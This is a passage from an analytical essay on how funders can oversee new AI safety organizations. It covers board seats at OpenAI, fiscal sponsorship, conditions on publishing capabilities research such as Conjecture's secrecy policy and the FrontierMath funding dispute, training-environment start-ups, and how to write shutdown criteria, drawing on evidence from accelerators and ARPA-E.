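A funder can also ask for a board seat. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab. Karnofsky joined the board, where he and another director took on oversight of OpenAI's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy said the case for the grant depended more on its partnership with OpenAI than on the value of the extra money. It expected OpenAI to be one of the leading AI developers and wanted to influence how the lab handled the risks. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy.

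The seat gave Karnofsky information and one vote, so he could argue against a plan but couldn't block one that most directors supported. The foundation's money, its other source of influence, mattered much less after 2019, when OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and Microsoft invested $1 billion, about 33 times the whole grant. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year the Amodeis and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, a competitor. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board later that year but didn't represent the foundation.

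On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors, including Toner, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, most likely for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Within five days the company agreed to reinstate Altman, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. Toner later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

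Supporters of the grant can point out that it put someone worried about catastrophic risks on the board while OpenAI was still small, and argue that the directors of 2023 were unusually willing to act. Critics answer that it gave money and respectability to a company that went on to speed up the race to build powerful AI. Karnofsky was on the board when OpenAI set up its profit-making arm, which made the later directors' position much weaker. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without him. But the $30 million didn't buy lasting control, and a funder who wants a board seat for influence should expect that influence to shrink as other money comes in.

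The events of 2023 also show how a board can keep a legal power it can no longer use. The directors could dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make the staff work for anyone else. Karnofsky's advice to watch for agreements that reduce a board's powers should probably also cover dependence on one investor or person, even when the bylaws stay the same.

State officials had more leverage. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. The restructuring OpenAI completed that October gives the nonprofit about 26% of the company and the power to appoint its directors. It is unclear whether the nonprofit will overrule the company on safety, since most of the same people sat on both boards at the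 start.

### Fiscal sponsors

Very few seed-stage organizations will attract an attorney general's attention, but many have a fiscal sponsor, whose power over them depends on the type of agreement.

In the closer kind of arrangement, the project is legally part of the sponsor. Brennan quotes Clara Collier, who ran the magazine *Asterisk* under Effective Ventures, as saying that she reported to the sponsor's chief executive and that the sponsor held the magazine's money and did its accounts. She had full control of the magazine itself, and its funds would go with her when it became independent. Such a sponsor normally just handles administration, but its board also governs the project and can close it. For example, a separate team within Effective Ventures ran Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford. After hearing from the main donor, the board decided to end the project and sell the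 building.

In a looser arrangement, known in the US as Model C, the project is a separate body and the sponsor treats it much like a grantee. Nonlinear had this kind of agreement with Rethink Charity, which accepted grants on its behalf, paid them out according to a budget and read its progress reports. Rethink Charity's board did not act as Nonlinear's board. According to Pace, the money for Alice and Chloe came from Spartz's personal funds, so even a sponsor who checked every payment would have seen nothing odd. Rethink Charity wound down its sponsorship program in 2022 because it thought other sponsors could do the job as well for a similar price.

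A dispute at Nonlinear, which acted as an incubator, shows why these agreements need to be in writing. Alice believed she was founding her own organization with money that Nonlinear had raised for it. Woods saw her as the manager of a Nonlinear project and accused her of trying to move $240,000 out of Nonlinear's control. Collier thought the messages Woods had published as evidence were consistent with Alice running her own incubated organization. Alice and Nonlinear might have avoided the dispute with a one-page agreement stating who owned the project, who could approve payments and what would happen to the money if Alice left.

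Ambitious Impact gives its new charities a fiscal sponsor, the Players Philanthropy Fund, which is a US public charity. The fund opens a separate bank account for each project, to receive the seed grant and pay the bills. A sponsor can then see within days if a project has spent half its money on travel, without waiting for a report from the founders.

US fiscal sponsors have a strong reason to check how their projects spend money, because sponsors can lose their tax exemption. In *Determination Letter 201712014* (2017), the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) revoked the exemption of a charity that had sponsored numerous projects, often without real control over their funds. The charity couldn't produce records showing that the money had gone to charitable purposes, and some of the projects benefited particular individuals.

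The staff of the charity behind Manifund worried about the same rules. In Manifold Markets' *Legal notes international payments fiscal sponsorship*, they wrote that they already asked themselves whether each project was charitable before approving it, but that they also needed to document this. Their solution was to leave a written comment on every approval. The notes also mention a duty to get a detailed account of foreign recipients' spending.

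All of this makes sponsors good at noticing misspent money, but it gives them much less reason to ask whether a campaign is alienating politicians or a tool is speeding up AI research. Charitable grants can legally fund such campaigns and tools. Sponsors also commonly charge a percentage of the money they handle, so they lose income when a project closes. Outsiders can't easily check on sponsors, because US charities don't have to list the projects they sponsor on their annual tax form. The Treasury is planning to change that, according to The Post Millennial's *Trump admin moves to require disclosure for non profit fiscal sponsors*.

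### Information, independence, time and a usable sanction

An overseer prevents harm only if she learns of the problem, has time to look into it, is independent enough to act on what she finds, and has a sanction that works. If each of these four conditions has an 80% chance of being met once the earlier ones have been, she succeeds about 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

Now suppose she hears only from the founder, so her chance of learning about the problem drops from 80% to 10%. Her chance of preventing the harm falls to about 5%. A sanction that never fails would raise that only to 6%, while a 50% chance of learning about the problem would raise it to 26%. These numbers are invented, but funders worried about a new organization often ask for more formal power, such as a board seat, when better information would be cheaper and do more good.

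Oversight is weakest at a different step in each case. Nonlinear's advisers lacked information and had no sanction to impose. Rethink Charity could withhold grants but could not see what was happening in the household. OpenAI's directors were independent and prepared to act, but their sanction failed. Ambitious Impact's trustees know the program well and can dismiss its managers, so the main concern there is the trustees' independence.

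A seed funder could deal with most of this in the grant agreement. It could ask for a board of three on which the founder has one vote, and choose at least one director who is neither a friend of the founder nor dependent on her for work. That director could see the bank account and would talk to every employee alone twice a year. In an organization with five employees, these interviews would take about ten hours a year. Staff would have the director's phone number from their first day. If the other directors ignored a serious warning, this director would be free to tell the funder before it decided on the next grant.

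## Can a funder limit what a new organization publishes about AI capabilities?

A funder worried about capabilities spillover can ask for a condition on what the organization publishes. A director who reads every bank statement and interviews every employee could still miss the harm in a research paper, because spillover usually comes from work that the founders are proud of and want people to see.

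Limiting publication is difficult because the same result often serves both safety and capabilities. Suppose a charity writes 300 hacking problems, each with a program that checks whether an AI model has solved it. A government could use them to find out when a new model has become dangerous. An AI developer could use them to make a model better at hacking, by having it attempt each problem thousands of times during training and using the checking program to reward the attempts that succeed. The charity can't easily prevent the second use without spoiling the first, because both need realistic problems and reliable checks.

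Safety funders knowingly pay for this kind of work. Open Philanthropy, for example, has invited proposals for harder tests of AI capabilities because many plans for governing AI depend on knowing what AI systems can do.

Publication is also hard to undo. A charity can stop a campaign it regrets, but it can delete only its own copy of a published paper. The *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) of Conjecture, a London AI safety company, told staff to assume that anything they made public would stay public permanently. Trying to hide it again could draw more attention to it.

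### What funders' terms cover

A publication condition can take several forms, and they differ in whom they bind.

| Form | Whom it binds | How long it lasts | What a funder can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion in a call for proposals | Applicants | Until the funder decides | Refuse the application |
| Clause in a grant agreement | The organization that signs | As long as the agreement states | Withhold unpaid money, refuse renewal or sue |
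| Review before publication | Authors who agreed to it | Until they publish | Nothing, unless the grant agreement requires the review |
| Internal secrecy policy | Staff and collaborators | As long as the leaders keep it | Nothing, unless the grant agreement requires the policy |
| Charter or legal form | Directors, and sometimes owners | Until someone with the power to change it does | Complain to a regulator, or sue if the charter allows it |

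Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, which closed in February 2026, is a recent example of the first form. The foundation planned to give $8 million to $10 million, typically in grants of $100,000 to $1 million. It considered the risk that the projects would speed up AI, for instance by producing useful training data, and so tried to define the call so that it "avoids incentivizing the development of capabilities with agentic or deceptive potential." The foundation thought the net effect was more likely to be good, partly because the sums were modest and the projects would apply existing models more than improve them.

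An exclusion like this can prevent a project from being funded, but it does little to limit what funded projects publish. A team with a grant for a fact-checking tool might discover a way to make models better at planning, and nothing in the call would stop the team from publishing it. For some of the research, Coefficient Giving preferred applicants who would make their test results easily accessible, in the hope that AI companies would compete to improve their scores.

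A larger call from the same foundation, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on technical AI safety research, offered about $40 million in 2025. New research organizations could apply for seed funding. The application instructions made payment conditional on legal checks, but didn't mention restrictions on what grantees could publish.

Publication conditions seem to be rare in the public terms of AI safety grants. Grant agreements are usually private, so some may contain conditions that outsiders don't know about. ARIA's cancelled £18 million award had a similar condition, which required a board to oversee the technology's release.

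### Conjecture's secrecy policy

Conjecture wrote much more detailed rules for itself. Its leaders expected some of its safety research to reveal ways to make AI more powerful, and in July 2022 they published the policy staff would follow when this happened.

Conjecture classified every project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project, while a looser group, such as the staff of another safety organization, could know about a private one. Any new technical project that could conceivably advance capabilities was supposed to start as secret. The presumed hazards included code that trains AI models faster, and even news of Conjecture's interest in a training technique that somebody else had already published, because this might draw attention to the technique.

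Conjecture's policy allowed a private project to become public only if everyone working on it agreed and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approved. Conjecture hoped to recruit well-known safety researchers as the outsiders, but hadn't confirmed any when it published the policy.

Conjecture justified the short lists with arithmetic much like that of the unilateralist's curse. If each of n people independently keeps a secret with probability q, they all keep it with probability q^n. For 30 people, that is 74% if each is 99% reliable, 21% at 95%, and 4% at 90%. If each person is 95% reliable, telling five people instead of 30 raises the probability from 21% to 77%.

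Staff were to sign nondisclosure agreements, and anyone who leaked on purpose, including senior leaders, would lose their job. But the company's head, Connor Leahy, was also the coordinator who knew every secret and decided whether a leak was deliberate. If he was the suspect, another senior manager would decide. The rules gave funders no role, and they bound junior staff much more tightly than the company's leaders, who could also rewrite them.

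In early 2023, Conjecture published a post proposing a new approach to building safer AI and said that outside reviewers had checked it under the policy. One reader complained that the policy explained how to keep a secret but, apart from five examples, gave little help in deciding which ideas were dangerous. Someone else asked which other organizations had public policies, and the replies didn't produce anything as detailed. Anthropic weighed releases case by case and had a formal review for difficult ones. Conjecture doesn't seem to have published a count of what it held back, so outsiders can't tell whether the secrecy prevented any harm.

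Before launching projects, staff at the incubator Nonlinear summarized the main articles on dangerous information and estimated that a newcomer could read the summaries and the most important articles in one to four hours. A founder who did this reading would be more likely to notice a problem but would still be free to publish.

### Catalyze's plan to protect the mission

Catalyze Impact faced the question directly when it presented its plans for an incubator. A reader wrote that all the leading AI companies seemed to have come from attempts to found AI safety organizations, and asked how Catalyze would avoid repeating this. (Another reader disputed the premise. Anthropic had openly intended to build large models from the beginning, and DeepMind didn't look like an attempt to found a safety organization.)

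Catalyze replied that it would select participants who cared strongly about impact and shared its values. It would then help them set up their organizations in ways that made a change of mission harder. This could mean writing a charter, choosing a suitable legal structure, and vetting or suggesting investors and board members.

These steps are sensible and cover more than publications, but they rely on the founders continuing to want the same thing. Founders can change their planned legal form, as Coordinal's did when they set up a company instead of a charity. A charter can also become hard to enforce once an organization depends on investors and staff who want something else. OpenAI's directors were in that position by 2023.

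One reader suggested that Catalyze keep an option to buy each organization for a billion dollars, so that its founders would gain little from raising its value above that. This would weaken the financial motive without requiring anyone to judge which research is dangerous. But it would also put off ordinary investors, and an organization can do a lot of harm before it is worth a billion dollars. Mechanize, one of the two start-ups that Kidd singled out, was valued at $500 million in April 2026, according to *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* from the company tracker Distill Intelligence, so it could have doubled in value before such an option had any use.

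### FrontierMath and OpenAI's money

Mechanize's founders came from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. A few months before they left, Epoch had its own dispute about who could use its work.

In November 2024 Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. Models available at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25%. OpenAI's funding of the benchmark then became public, and a contractor complained that mathematicians who wrote problems for it hadn't known about the funding (Fortune, 2025).

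Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of Epoch's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It can see all the problems and the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was holding back for independent tests. Epoch can test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before announcing o3.

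Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. Critics answered that OpenAI could still benefit by testing many small experimental models, seeing which changes improved the score, and using those changes in its next large model. If Epoch had kept the problems and tested only finished models, OpenAI would have learned far less from them. One defender of the benchmark thought telling the world how fast AI was improving probably mattered more than any speedup in AI progress it caused.

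So a publication condition was in force, but it protected OpenAI. It kept the problems confidential, which any good test needs, but also kept the public from learning who had paid. A philanthropic funder's rule against publishing dangerous material wouldn't have helped, because Epoch gave one AI company privileged access to the material instead of publishing it. A funder could have guarded against this by requiring Epoch to tell its donors and contributors before selling an AI developer ownership of its work or early access to it.

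Epoch AI later said that even under the contract, it had been free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but it had told only some of them. It has since promised to tell all contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. This is an internal policy, which Epoch could drop.

### Mechanize

In April 2025 Besiroglu and two colleagues, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, left Epoch to start Mechanize. They planned to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data that would "enable the full automation of the economy." Fortune reported that people on social media attacked the plan and questioned Epoch's integrity. People were angry partly because Epoch had received grants from Open Philanthropy and raised funds among effective altruists.

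No public grant condition seems to have covered this, and an ordinary one wouldn't have applied, because a grant agreement binds the organization that signs it and Mechanize's three founders had left Epoch. California, where Mechanize is based, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop former employees from competing. A confidentiality agreement could have kept the founders from taking unpublished problems with them, and Habryka wondered whether Mechanize would have to pay Epoch to use its benchmarks. But the founders' main assets were probably their knowledge and reputations, which no grant agreement could have kept at Epoch.

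Selecting for values, as Catalyze proposed, might have done more. Several people pointed out that the founders had for some time been openly skeptical of the usual arguments about AI risk. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's head, said he had started Epoch partly to learn more about AI risk and had become less worried as he learned. A donor who wanted every employee to be concerned about AI risk could have asked about their views.

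Another commenter wondered whether an organization whose views change should return its unspent money. In February 2023 Epoch was raising funds to last until September 2025, a long time in AI. A grant agreement could require the organization to report a major change of mission and return what is left. For a research group, this might do more harm than good, because if researchers lose their funding when they become less worried about AI, readers would have little reason to trust them when they report that they are still worried.

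### Start-ups that sell training environments

Mechanize is part of a fast-growing industry that sells training environments. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter that Epoch publishes, describe these as simulated settings in which an AI model can practice, such as a copy of the Airbnb website. The model gets a task, perhaps finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city, and a grader, usually a program, scores its attempt. The developer then adjusts the model to make successful strategies more likely. The second use of the hacking problems is this same kind of training.

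Individual tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000, and contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. Barber and Denain call the supply of good tasks and environments a key bottleneck in making models more capable, so a start-up that sells them supplies something AI companies need.

A publication condition would have little effect on a business that sells environments to AI companies. Founders told Barber and Denain that a customer pays four or five times as much for exclusive use, which gives the seller a strong reason to keep its work secret. Mechanize works with Anthropic, according to Dataconomy. It could obey a total ban on publishing and still sell environments to Anthropic. A funder would need a condition on sales to restrict this.

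In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Habryka warned that encouraging young people to found AI safety organizations would by default produce "vaguely safety-adjacent RL [reinforcement learning] environments that get sold to big labs." He guessed that this made things worse, though he wasn't confident. Kidd replied that he had counted two such start-ups, against about 150 safety organizations. Habryka answered that selling such environments had only just become very profitable, and offered to bet that there would be many more such start-ups within one or two years.

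About a year later, he looks right about the business. In July 2026 Bespoke Labs raised $40 million to build environments, from investors including insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026). Two days later, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reported Mercor's acquisition of Deeptune. Another seller, Fleet, has been valued at $750 million, according to *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* (Palazzolo).

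But Habryka's bet was about start-ups that come out of AI safety, and none of these deals shows that one did. The closest to a new case is Andon Labs, which the market tracker Synaptic includes in a list of environment start-ups. One of its founders, writing for the company, urged technical people with a passion for AI safety to launch start-ups instead of joining large AI companies. However, Synaptic describes the company's work as testing the safety and coherence of AI agents, and the company first raised money in April 2024. If it belongs on the list at all, Kidd missed it. Nobody seems to have repeated his count, and the second year of Habryka's window runs until late 2027.

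People also disagree about whether these environments do harm. Another commenter in the thread thought safety-related ones were good on balance because, for example, training models to lie less would make the lies that matter easier to notice and the models more useful for safety research. Habryka accepted that some environments might help, but he expected most to resemble a Wikipedia navigation exercise that mainly makes the model more capable, though its makers say it reduces false statements. To tell the two kinds apart, a funder would have to look at the tasks themselves, because both kinds of start-up would describe their work as safety.

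### The case against conditions

The same ambiguity makes it hard to write a condition that applies to the right projects. *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, a forum post written after the Mechanize announcement, describes its author's "constant whiplash" after three years of thinking about the question. Founders who want to test AI models are told that they are just doing the AI companies' work for them. A strict ban on anything useful to developers would exclude these founders, Mechanize, and most of the research that Coefficient Giving funds.

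Secrecy makes safety research slower and harder to check. Conjecture acknowledged that secrecy could hurt productivity, and that researchers benefit a lot from asking many people about their work. Outsiders can't find the mistakes in a paper they never see. Some people in the field would still go further than Conjecture did and share almost all ideas about AI only among trusted researchers. Secrecy also interferes with the other safeguards. Reviewers rely on a founder's past work, and they may be unable to tell a founder whose best work is secret from one who has done nothing. A funder who pays in stages needs results to look at.

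It may also achieve very little if large companies will soon make the same discovery. If n companies each have a probability p of finding a result in any given month, independently of one another, the average wait until one of them finds it is

1 / (1 − (1 − p)^n) months

With ten companies and a 10% chance each, that is about a month and a half. With only one company, it is ten months. The numbers are invented, but a small charity probably gains little by hiding an obvious next step and much more by hiding an idea nobody else is pursuing. The calculation somewhat understates the value of secrecy, because a company that makes a discovery may keep it to itself, while a paper gives it to everyone.

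Enforcement is the most serious practical problem. Once an organization has spent a $150,000 grant, the funder can only withhold the next one. The funder could sue, but the organization may have no money, and winning wouldn't undo the publication. The threat of refusing another grant is weakest against a founder who has discovered something AI companies want, because she won't need the grant if one of them offers her a million dollars a quarter.

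A narrow condition would avoid some of these problems. It could cover only the kinds of work the funder lists, such as faster training methods and large sets of training tasks. A named outside reviewer would have two weeks to object, after which the founders could publish. The funder could withhold the last fifth of the grant, or $30,000 of a $150,000 grant, until the review was over. The condition should also require the founders to notify the funder before they sell any of the listed work to an AI developer or give one private access to it.

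## When should a project be shut down, and who decides?

If the earlier safeguards miss a bad project, someone can still close it. The reason may be that the organization is doing harm, that it is doing some good but less than the same people and money could do elsewhere, or that it has run out of money, which can happen to excellent organizations too.

Alvea, a biotech start-up, closed for the second reason. In late 2021 it began developing a vaccine that could be stored at room temperature, aimed at the Omicron variant of COVID-19, and it soon had a candidate in a clinical trial. As the pandemic changed, the case for the vaccine weakened, and Alvea dropped it. It then spent about a year looking for other uses for its fast drug-development methods. It concluded that its prospects didn't justify several more years of money, time and energy, and returned its remaining funds to investors.

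Arkose, a nonprofit that tried to bring experienced machine-learning professionals into AI safety research, closed because it couldn't raise money. Between December 2023 and June 2025, its staff had one-on-one calls with 311 people. About half gave feedback right after their first call, and 78% of those, about 126 people or 40% of everyone Arkose called, said it had sped up their involvement in AI safety. Feedback given so soon doesn't show that anyone changed careers, but the results weren't obviously bad. Arkose applied to all the major funders interested in this kind of work and got little or no explanation for their refusals, so its staff never learned whether funders thought the work was harmful, weak or just slightly less promising than something else.

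### Writing a shutdown criterion

A shutdown criterion needs to specify what will be measured, what result would trigger closure, when the decision will be made and who will make it. Founders who promise only to close "if we aren't having enough impact" will nearly always conclude that their impact is enough.

Take a charity with four staff that writes tests of whether AI models can break into computer networks. It has a grant of $720,000 for 18 months and spends $40,000 a month. The founder sits on the board with two directors who don't work there. Before the work starts, the board and the funder could agree on something like this:

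| Reason to close | Measure | Threshold | Date | Decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Whether an AI developer is using the tests to make models better at hacking | Credible evidence: pause. Strong evidence and no way to stop it: close | Every three months, and after any report | The two outside directors |
| Better uses for the money | How many of five intended users have relied on the tests in a real decision | Fewer than two | End of month 9 | The whole board, after the funder gives its view in writing |
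| No money | Cash in the bank | $160,000, with no new grant signed | End of every month | The founder, or the outside directors if she doesn't act within a week |

The harm criterion has two thresholds because a pause costs much less than closing. Let q be the probability that the suspicion is correct, D the damage that stopping would prevent, and C the value of the good work that stopping would lose. Stopping is worthwhile if

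q × D > C

If a one-month pause would lose $40,000 of useful work and could prevent $1 million of damage, pausing is justified when the chance that the suspicion of harm is correct is above 4%. If closing the project would lose $400,000 of useful work and could prevent the same damage, the chance has to be above 40%. Nobody can put reliable dollar figures on this kind of damage, but the directors can still agree in advance to pause on evidence that wouldn't justify closing.

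Closing a project also wouldn't retrieve tests a developer had already copied. A harm criterion is more useful against harm that continues or grows, such as a campaign that alienates more officials every month. Sometimes the directors could end the harm by dropping only one activity.

The second criterion is the hardest to set because it depends on how the project compares with others the founder may know nothing about. Two users out of five might be a good result if the funder's next-best option is a mediocre training course, but a poor one if the funder is turning away excellent research groups. So the funder needs to explain what it would otherwise do with the money.

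The $160,000 threshold is the cost of closing properly: $80,000 for two months' notice at full spending, $60,000 in severance pay, and $20,000 for lawyers and final accounts. The charity reaches that point at the end of month 14. If a funder takes four months to decide on a new grant, the founder has to apply by the end of month 10. The second check comes at month 9 so that its result can still affect the application.

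### Should more charities close?

Joey Savoie, the Ambitious Impact co-founder, thinks charities close too rarely. He argued this in the comments on *Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations*, a pseudonymous forum post whose author worried that they close too often. The post's example was the Center for Effective Aid Policy, whose closure drew a lot of praise on the forum. The post's author had no strong view on whether that closure was right, but pointed out that relationships and expertise in aid policy can take years to produce results.

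Savoie replied that even in Ambitious Impact's own cohorts, people tended to keep weak projects running. He thought a charity should be judged against what else its money and staff could do. In a cohort of six, he expected that closing the bottom two after two years and moving their staff and funding to the top two would do far more good. That would close about a third of the charities, which he estimated was about double Ambitious Impact's actual rate. His estimate implies that the actual rate is around one in six.

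Suppose the six charities each spend $300,000 a year and produce 10, 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1 units of good, for a total of 30. Closing the last two loses 3 units and frees $600,000. If that money goes to the top two and does half as much good per dollar as their existing budgets, it produces another 9 units, and the total rises to 36. The move raises the total as long as the extra money does more than a sixth as much good per dollar as those budgets.

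These figures assume that someone can rank the charities correctly. If the ranking after two years were no better than chance, the same policy would reduce the total from 30 to 25 on average. The forum post also warned that a project with a 20% chance of a transformative success may be worth continuing even though it will probably look like a failure. A charity with a 20% chance of producing 50 units, and otherwise none, has an expected value of 10, as much as the best charity in the example, but it will come last four times out of five.

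The post accepts Savoie's argument about money but suggests that founders and funders could reasonably reach different conclusions about whether to close a charity. A funder can move its grant to a better charity. The staff of a closed charity often join other Ambitious Impact charities or organizations such as GiveWell, which attract strong applicants anyway, so their arrival may add less than the money does. Savoie guessed that about 75% of these staff go on to something most people would consider very high impact.

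A founder may also find money that would never go to the top two. If an outside foundation funds the charity that produces 2 units and has no interest in the others, closing it loses those 2 units with no gain elsewhere. Another commenter noted that funders outside effective altruism often want to see three or four years of work first, so a two-year cutoff would close some charities just before they could apply. Savoie agreed that outside money changes the calculation, but said that at Ambitious Impact it tends to go to charities that were already doing well.

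His argument is in one way stronger in AI safety, because most charities there depend on the same funders. But ranking six AI safety groups after two years is much harder than ranking six vaccination charities, which weakens the argument. A funder could probably still spot a group that had produced almost nothing, and closing that group wouldn't require a full ranking.

### Why organizations have closed

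Some closures have little to do with poor results. Ambitious Impact (AIM) ended Founding to Give, a program for start-ups whose founders promised to give effective charities half of their proceeds from selling the company. In two years the program attracted over 3,000 applications and launched 24 start-ups. AIM thought several versions of it were promising, but that the best ones would take AIM too far from nonprofits, and it looked for someone else to run them. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project ended mainly because of staffing (Kagan, Leung and Clifford, 2021, *What we learned from a year incubating longtermist entrepreneurship*).

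Two closures from outside AI safety show that an organization can plan its ending. *Is there a good way for an NGO to go out of business?* (Jóźwiak, 2025) describes WaterSHED, which set out to build a market for water and sanitation products in Cambodia within ten years and then leave. It closed in 2021. Avert, a British HIV charity, closed in 2024 after 38 years, while its finances were still fairly healthy, and handed its work to three organizations in Africa.

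| Organization or program | Closed | Stated reason | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project | 2021 | Staffing, and some doubt about its direction and value | Not stated |
| WaterSHED | 2021 | Planned ten-year term | Its leaders, in advance |
| Alvea | 2023 | Prospects didn't justify further investment | The company |
| Maternal Health Initiative | 2024 | Program less effective than expected | Its two founders |
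| Avert | 2024 | Transfer of its work to African organizations | The charity |
| Arkose | 2025 | No funding | Its staff, after funders refused |
| Center for AI Policy | 2025 | No funding | Funders, in effect |
| Coordinal Research (hibernating) | 2026 | No larger grant | Its remaining founder |
| Founding to Give | 2026 | Focus on incubating nonprofits | AIM |

None of these organizations gave harm as its reason for closing, and none seems to have closed because it met a preset harm criterion. WaterSHED comes closest to having followed a rule, but its rule only set a closing date. The list favors organizations that were willing to explain themselves publicly, so it may miss harmful ones whose founders preferred to leave quietly. Even so, there seems to be no documented case in AI safety of shutdown criteria stopping a harmful project.

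When asked why funders had turned Arkose down, its staff guessed that the funders might have feared clumsy outreach would put senior researchers off AI safety. If the guess is right, a concern about harm helped close the organization, but nobody gave the staff a chance to answer it or to change how they made the calls.

The reasons are even less clear for the Center for AI Policy, which promoted its own model legislation in Washington. Some sympathetic commenters suspected that press coverage had made donors nervous about links to advocacy groups. One suggested that funders with investments in AI companies might avoid groups that wanted to slow AI down, but wasn't confident that this explained the center's trouble. A lack of money can close a group that is harmful, ineffective or unpopular with influential people, and outsiders can't tell these cases apart.

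### Evidence from start-ups

Start-ups provide better evidence on whether outside judgement leads founders to stop. Sandy Yu's *How Do Accelerators Impact the Performance of High-Technology Ventures?* compares about 900 companies from 13 accelerators, which give young companies money, contacts and advice, with 900 similar companies that didn't go through one. The accelerator companies closed earlier and more often, and had raised less money by the time they closed. Yu attributes this to accelerators giving founders better information about their chances. A separate comparison with rejected applicants supported the findings.

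Matching companies on observable traits doesn't remove every difference, though. Accelerators may attract founders who are more willing to drop one idea and try another.

Accelerators also vary a great deal. *Beyond Demo Day* (Baek and Hegde, 2026) studied 329 of them using data on about 750,000 US start-ups. It estimated how much each accelerator improved its companies' results, adjusting for the tendency of better companies to join better programs. The accelerators that helped most were also more likely to speed up the closure of weaker ventures. But most accelerators left their companies worse off than if they had joined none, a share that NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* puts at about 60–80%. Founders who get bad advice may close a good project or continue a poor one, so an AI safety incubator can't assume that more closures mean it is advising well.

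Sabrina Howell's *Are New Venture Competitions Useful?* (2017) came closer to isolating the effect of bad news. It covers 4,328 ventures in 87 competitions where founders present their plans to judges. In 53 of the competitions, founders learned only whether they had won, while in the other 34 they also received a private email with their rank. Neither the founders nor the judges knew beforehand that ranks would be sent.

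Howell looked only at the losers, comparing how often low-ranked and high-ranked ventures closed. The gap between them reflects the quality of the ventures and, in competitions that gave feedback, also what the founders learned. The difference in this gap between competitions with and without feedback is therefore an estimate of the effect of learning about a low rank. In the published version, *Learning from Feedback* (Howell, 2021), learning about a low rank increased closures by 13%. If half of the low-ranked ventures would have closed anyway, that is six or seven more closures per hundred. Most of the extra closures came within six months.

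So founders do listen, but a low rank alone doesn't persuade many of them. They responded more when more judges had scored their ventures. Founders of riskier ventures responded less, as did those who had already raised outside money. Howell points out that this can be rational, because waiting is more valuable when the outcome is very uncertain and the founders can't recover what they have spent. AI safety organizations are usually in that position, so a funder who wants a founder to take bad news seriously should probably make sure it comes from several people.

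Negative feedback also needs to lead the right founders to close. In another set of competitions, which assigned judges at random, negative feedback made weaker firms more likely to close and stronger ones more likely to keep operating. This suggests that good founders can hear criticism without giving up.

### How ARPA-E ends projects

Start-up founders decide whether to continue. The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which funds risky energy research for the US government, gives more of that power to its staff. A program director reviews each project every quarter, rates it green, yellow or red, and can recommend changing its goals, budget or length, or ending it. Green means the project is on track, yellow means it has missed milestones but can recover, and red means it has missed a major milestone and may not recover.

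The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), drawing on an analysis by Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, reports that 25 of 440 completed projects (about 6%) ended early, most often because they failed to meet milestones. Elsewhere it counts only 234 completed projects, which would make the share about 11%. Most projects that got into serious trouble kept their funding, since 39% of projects were rated red in at least one quarter.

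ARPA-E has no fixed rule for ending a project, such as ending it after two red quarters in a row. Quarter-to-quarter changes in project ratings give an idea of what such a rule would have done.

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

If only a project's latest rating affects the next one, about a third of the projects with two reds in a row would have improved in the following quarter, and a strict rule would have closed them. The National Academies defend managers' discretion for this sort of reason. For example, a lead researcher might be ill for a few months, and the project could recover when she returned.

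When managers have discretion, a project's rating can improve because the manager changed the target. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed. Such changes are often sensible in research, where the first results may show that the original goal was pointless. But if the founder and funder of a small charity like each other, they could keep lowering the target until no result would count as failure. The criterion in the worked example allows some flexibility if the outside directors have to approve any change and write down why.

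Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, found that ARPA-E's managers reacted more strongly to poor than to good performance when they changed budgets and timelines. Projects they shortened or cut also produced less in the short term than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. This comparison can't show whether the managers correctly identified weak projects or the cuts disrupted the research.

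Other public funders have rarely ended projects for poor results. The Advanced Technology Program, an older US scheme that supported industrial research, made 768 awards between 1990 and September 2004, and 77 ended early. More than half of those ended because the companies' plans, owners or markets had changed. About 11 of the 77 (14%) ended for lack of technical progress.

### Why closing is hard

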